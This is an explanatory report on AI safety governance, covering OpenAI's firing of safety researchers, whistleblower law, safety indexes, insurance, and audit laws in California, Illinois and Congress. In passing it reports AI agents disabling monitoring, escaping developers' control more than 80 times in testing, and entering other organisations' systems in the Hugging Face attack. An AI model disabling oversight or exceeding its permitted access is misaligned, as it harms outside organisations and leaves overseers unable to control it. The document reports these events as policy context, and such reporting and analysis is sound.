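The researchers say the company used pretexts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI told Wang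 she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The company said the breach of trust was more serious than the researchers' open letter suggested, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and had supported and promoted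 the researchers' work. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers say in their letter that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the Hugging Face investigation went along. If so, the researchers could have broken a rule while believing they were doing their jobs.

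The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is right. CNBC reported that Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November. Employees outside OpenAI's approved list still can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's embedded evaluators unless the evaluators involve the company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

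### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. This leaves a large gap in AI, where dangerous conduct is often legal. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter about the lack of protection for people who want to speak up (CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). But federal securities rules prohibit companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the commission, alleging that the company's agreements could penalise employees for going to federal regulators.

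California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause for their belief and must tell one of the following:

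- the state's attorney general
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over them at work
- a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem

An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the list. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni or Korbak for what they told METR, this part of the law probably wouldn't help them. Korbak might have a better claim if he could show that his warnings to managers contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

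A good law isn't enough if employees don't trust their company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

This judgement comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms, and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a company survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted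 the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
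| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry's weakest domain was existential safety, which means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Since the previous edition, only Meta's overall grade had risen, while four companies' grades had fallen.

Comparing companies can reveal a pattern that one company's documents would not show. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

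Surveys can also reveal facts that companies hadn't volunteered. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about outside testing before release. xAI answered that it had commissioned none for the model in question, and OpenAI said it had the final say on what its system cards included. But companies can decline to answer. In 2026, four of the nine companies didn't return the survey, including xAI for the first time.

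### Can a company improve its grade with paperwork?

The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It often can't tell whether a company is careless or just secretive. The grades therefore measure disclosure as well as safety. Because the six domains count equally, a company that raised its information-sharing grade from F to B would add half a point to its overall score without making any model safer. That is more than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

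EleutherAI made a similar complaint about a different ranking, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic model facts, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators also reflect its own campaigns. It grades companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could sincerely oppose the ban and still have excellent safeguards. The effect on any one grade is probably small, but a critic could reasonably ask the institute to leave the statement out.

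### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

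The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than any other company.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the lower figure fits their other results. They scored 16 companies on three indicators, so the maximum total was 48 points. Eleven companies met none of the indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. No other company did as well, so the remaining two must have met one each, which brings the total to 8 points, or 17 per cent.

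A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its promise on security and still score zero. Companies also have a stronger case for secrecy about security than about the other commitments, because details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Still, at least one company had met each of the three security indicators publicly, so the others could probably disclose more.

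A high score can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. OpenAI's points for testing came from its own documents, and the study excluded press reports, so the alleged rush to test GPT-4o couldn't affect its score. Watchdogs can check whether a company claims to run a test, but they often need an insider to tell them whether it ran the test properly.

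### What insurers can demand

An insurer can refuse to cover a careless company or charge it more, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does. But a liability insurer cares only about harm its client might have to pay for. In the earlier example, where developers bore 30 of 100 units of harm, the insurer would have no reason to prevent the other 70.

Concentration also makes frontier developers hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 ordinary businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim in any year. It can expect about 50 claims a year, costing $500 million, and the number won't vary much from year to year. Now suppose it covers five developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion claim. The expected cost is still $500 million a year, but most years would have no claims, and a single claim would use up 20 years of premiums. The insurer would also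 have very little experience to help it estimate the chance of a claim.

Insurers have been cautious. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Newer specialists such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company mainly insure businesses that use AI agents. These businesses may then ask developers for safer models, but that pressure is indirect.

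A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also go without insurance if it dislikes the conditions. Policies are private contracts, so outsiders often would not know whether the terms had made a developer more careful.

### What customers ask for

Large customers can refuse to buy a model without certain safeguards, but they can also push for fewer limits. In the best-known dispute between a developer and a large customer, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

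Defence customers may have had more influence over the industry as a whole. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military use and began seeking defence work. Money was probably one reason, though political pressure and changing views about national security may also have mattered.

Commercial buyers seem to reward companies more for reporting what a model can do than for reporting how it might fail. The study of White House commitments found that all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, and it attributes this to market forces. Only two had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. A buyer who wants a safer supplier can consult the Index, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the Index's scores don't certify how safe any particular model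 is in use.

Buyers of the most capable models also have limited bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers for their cybersecurity models, so a bank that wants early access is in a poor position to demand better safeguards, although it can sometimes gain leverage by making developers compete for its business.

### Which decisions changed?

The evidence that pressure works is strongest for employees. They got Sam Altman reinstated at OpenAI in 2023, and former employees' complaints preceded the company's decision to void its non-disparagement terms. Criticism from researchers also led Anthropic to stop secretly weakening some of Fable 5's answers. Only the last two cases concerned safety or openness, and neither company had to give up much.

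The link between pressure and company behavior is weaker for larger decisions. Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers, but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents also gave him reasons to. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it may have been responding to European and American disclosure rules that were about to take effect. The study of White House commitments could not show what companies would have done without them.

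Rankings may still help indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index of how technology companies respect users' rights, which found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI ranking could similarly give employees, buyers or legislators better arguments, even if no company changed a policy just to improve its grade.

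## What changes when law backs private safety work?

Without a law, an outside evaluator can work inside a frontier developer only as long as the developer allows it. A law can penalize developers for refusing access and set terms that each evaluator would otherwise have to negotiate. The laws passed so far do only part of this, and a developer in the United States can still choose its own evaluator.

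### From a promise to a duty

A private evaluator needs entry to the company, information, protection against retaliation, and payment. It also needs developers to face consequences if they ignore its findings. The table shows how much of this each kind of legal backing provides.

| Legal backing | Entry and information | Protection and payment | Consequences for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
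| Voluntary promise | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the contract provides | Bad publicity |
| Official list of qualified evaluators, which nobody has to use | Still by invitation | The state can require independence and ban pay that depends on results | None |
| Certification in exchange for a legal benefit | The developer has to admit an auditor to keep the benefit | The certifier needs a licence, so the state can set conditions | Loss of the benefit |
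| Compulsory audit | The developer must admit an auditor, but may choose which one | The developer usually pays | Fines |

Even the last step, a compulsory audit law, gives evaluators more customers but gives no particular evaluator the right to audit a developer. If a developer hired a lenient auditor, METR couldn't use the law to demand access too. That would change only if a regulator assigned the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

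### Ball's bargain over liability

Ball's proposal for private governance sits on the third step. It works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses a body, which certifies it and audits it once a year.
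4. While certified, the developer is protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or loss) when other people misuse its models.
5. The commission periodically reviews the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims normally couldn't sue the developer, but they could if the model had escaped from the developer's own test and defrauded them.

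Ball offers this protection because he thinks courts are badly suited to deciding who should pay for misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, which will often be the frontier developer even if another company was more careless. He adds that about half of the compensation in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under a government scheme for vaccine injuries.

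However, protecting developers from misuse claims would give them less reason to be careful. In the earlier worked example, they bore 30 of the 100 units of harm their products might cause, and this protection would reduce that share. The public would then be worse off unless the private body's standards did more to prevent harm than the threat of lawsuits had. Ball suggests weaker protections that would preserve more of that threat. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

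Ball argues that rival developers could also share safety information through a private body, with less antitrust risk than if they dealt with one another directly.

### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his proposal from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

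In their design, the government decides what outcomes companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, but not how they should achieve them. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, and each regulated company has to buy the services of one of them. The regulators develop their own methods, such as risk assessments or software that monitors the company, and the government checks whether they achieve the required outcomes.

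| | Ball | Hadfield and Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Who licenses the regulators? | A commission of officials and appointed outsiders | The government |
| Who chooses a developer's regulator? | The developer | The developer, which can also switch |
| Who sets the goal? | The commission licenses bodies to reduce injury and loss of property, and each writes its own standards | The government |
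| What should prevent leniency? | A regulator that loses its licence takes its clients' legal protection with it | The government checks results and controls licences |

Both designs let the company choose who regulates it. Because these regulators compete for clients, unlike a single government agency, they have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The danger is that they will attract clients by asking less of them.

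*Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that the approach won't work in all circumstances. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, gives a basic answer to the problem of leniency: the government sets the same public goals for all regulators, so they compete on the price and efficiency of their services but not on how far they achieve those goals.

This works only if the government can tell when a regulator is falling short. It could tell fairly quickly for common harms such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance. The government would have to judge them on lesser signs, such as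 near misses, which it would learn about mainly from the companies and the regulators.

Ball would use collective punishment to deter developers from choosing bodies known for leniency. If developers A and B both choose such a body and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and A loses its protection too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

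How well the threat of revocation deters developers from choosing a lenient body depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose that a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year in safety costs, and that losing legal protection would cost it $300 million. Choosing the lenient body would lose the developer money on average only if the chance of revocation were above about 7 per cent a year. If the commission revoked licences after only half of serious failures, the chance of a serious failure would have to be above about 13 per cent a year.

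### A market with five customers

Ball sees an advantage in having few frontier developers, because a government can keep track of them without a large staff. But these developers are also the regulators' customers, and having so few customers is a problem for a market in regulators.

Suppose each of five developers would pay $40 million a year for regulation, and a competent regulator costs $100 million a year to run. Their combined $200 million could support at most two regulators. One of the two would have at most two clients and would lose at least half its income if one left, so it would find it very hard to be strict. A developer that thought its regulator was incompetent or too expensive would have only one alternative.

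The threat of collective punishment also becomes less credible. If two bodies certified all five developers, revoking the larger body's licence would remove protection from at least three developers, including some that had done nothing wrong. A commission might hesitate to do that to most of an important industry. On the other hand, a developer with only two fellow clients can watch them fairly closely and has good reason to complain if one is careless.

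The market would be larger if regulators worked in several countries, which both designs allow, or if it included businesses that use AI as well as those that build it, as Hadfield and Clark propose. A regulator with hundreds of banks and hospitals as clients could lose one and stay in business. But checking a hospital's scheduling tool takes different skills from investigating whether a frontier model deceives its developer, so competition among regulators of hospitals wouldn't necessarily produce competition among regulators of frontier developers.

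For frontier companies alone, a single body with guaranteed funding and the power to assign auditors looks more practical than a competitive market. It would lose some of the experimentation that Ball, Hadfield and Clark value, and would itself be an attractive target for regulatory capture.

### What became of the bargain in California

California came close to testing Ball's idea. *SB 813* (2026), from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, as the source of a bill on independent verification. An earlier version of the bill created a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026).

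Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. An audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The final law drops Ball's main reward for taking part, which leaves developers with more reason to be careful but less reason to hire a verifier.

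The law tries to protect verifiers' independence. A verifier can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the result, and the company can't control its conclusions. Each year the verifier must report its methods and any changes to its funding that affect its independence. If it redacts part of the report, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

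Newsom signed a companion bill the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it will require auditors to join a public register before they sell or carry out certain AI audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it probably covers checks on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires, but it might not cover tests of what a model can do.

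The legislature also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to a frontier developer the day after finishing the report. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are also exempt from some of the new independence rules, presumably because their profession already has its own.

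### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise, the law closely resembles those of California and New York, which rely mainly on companies to report on themselves.

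The Act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover outside evaluations and risks from a company's internal use of its models. The law also sets rules on access and publication for audits.

But the developer writes the framework, and if it commits to little, an auditor who checks compliance may find nothing wrong. The developer also hires the auditor, much as polluting plants did in Gujarat under the ordinary rules. The state can fine a developer that skips the audit, but nobody repeats the auditor's work on a random sample of companies.

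The table compares the main rules, including two that rest on voluntary signatures.

| Rule | Who must act | Who checks | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state agency; developers don't have to hire a verifier | The agency designates verifiers | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | A verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who carry out covered AI audits | The same agency | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
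| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor hired by the developer | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Civil penalties, but no right for private parties to sue |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers that signed it, for their riskiest models | Independent outside evaluators, with the European AI Office supervising | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | None for leaving the Code; up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
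| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Illinois's audit requirement starts a year after developers must begin following the law, based on the start dates in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers testing of the models themselves in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one that has already had a full assessment, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter because there are so few evaluators. The Code also comes closer than the American laws to the safe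 harbor that researchers have asked for, because signatories promise not to take legal action against certain outside evaluators who test their released models in good faith.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply either way, so a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. This gives the Code more force than the White House Accord, which has no law behind it.

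### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would apply the idea of licensed verifiers nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require independent organisations to review large developers and judge whether each had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Fathom (2026) describes a system much like a regulatory market. The government would license competing verifiers, hold them to a single public standard and revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. Fathom promotes this model and welcomed the bill, but it also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe was imminent.

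OpenAI supports the bill's compulsory audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Yet the company still restricts what its own evaluators may see. A strict voluntary audit might put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but an audit that every rival has to undergo doesn't. OpenAI may also prefer one federal law to different state laws.

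The bill hadn't passed by the start of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, and that the original bill would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than itself. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

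Democrats won the House in November, so Trahan's party will take control in January of the committee responsible for her bill. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins, so she would have to introduce hers again.

### California sues OpenAI

A state can also use laws that were not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community.

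Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count the violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably still matter more than the penalties.

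OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

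The case shows that an attorney general can demand information that an invited evaluator such as METR can only request. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, the company told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks.

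The suit may also affect what companies are willing to publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Strauss and colleagues had warned that companies would hide safety data if it could be used against them in court. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, so a company that published nothing could face a similar suit.

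Ball's legal protection wouldn't have prevented this case even if it had been in force, because the state is suing under its own laws over what OpenAI's agents did in OpenAI's tests.

### The case against legal backing

Some of the objections are about cost. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5–10 million a year. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but the law charges its registration fees to auditors. If 50 auditors covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year. Accenture could pay this far more easily than a small non-profit could, so a law meant to improve evaluation could reduce the choice of evaluators. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter from a software industry lobby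 group, opposes the bill.

Rules written too early can cover the wrong models or companies. Ball points out that several proposed and existing laws defined frontier models by measures that suited older training methods. Those definitions would have missed some of the most capable models once developers began to improve them through large amounts of reinforcement learning. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can also start to cover smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Ball would regulate the largest developers as companies instead of setting a threshold for each model. The rules would then also cover their internal models and procedures.

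Fixed costs hurt small companies most. A $5 million audit is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Regulation can entrench the leading companies this way, and OpenAI's support for compulsory audits will strengthen the suspicion that it does. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard.

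The evidence that these laws entrench the leading companies is weak so far. Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would vary a developer's duties with its size. A start-up below the threshold would gain a small cost advantage over the leaders. The risk of entrenchment would grow if legislators lowered the threshold, or if large customers began to demand the same audit from every supplier. Companies' influence over the audit criteria may be a bigger concern. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who could help write criteria that their own employers already meet.

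A shortage of evaluators is a more immediate problem, though perhaps the shortage is more of skills than of people. If each audit took 100 person-weeks, or six people working for about four months, auditing five developers once a year would take 500 person-weeks, or roughly eleven full-time staff. Even a small industry could supply that many people, but it would be harder to find eleven who understood frontier models and had no ties to the companies that build them.

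A deeper objection is that evaluation science is weak, and requiring audits by law doesn't make the available tests reliable. Cotra's doubts about whether anyone can yet "audit" a frontier model apply equally to legally required audits. Suppose that one developer in ten has inadequate safeguards against misuse, and that audits catch half of these and never fail a developer whose safeguards are adequate. Then about one in 19 of the developers that pass still has inadequate safeguards. Ball's scheme would also protect that developer from many of the lawsuits that might have exposed the problem.

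The objection is much weaker against laws that give a passing audit less weight. In California, a court can consider an audit as evidence and still find that the developer was careless. Illinois mainly asks auditors to check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, which they can often do without a reliable test for deception. Such audits don't answer the hardest questions about a model, but they could show whether a company ran the tests it promised.
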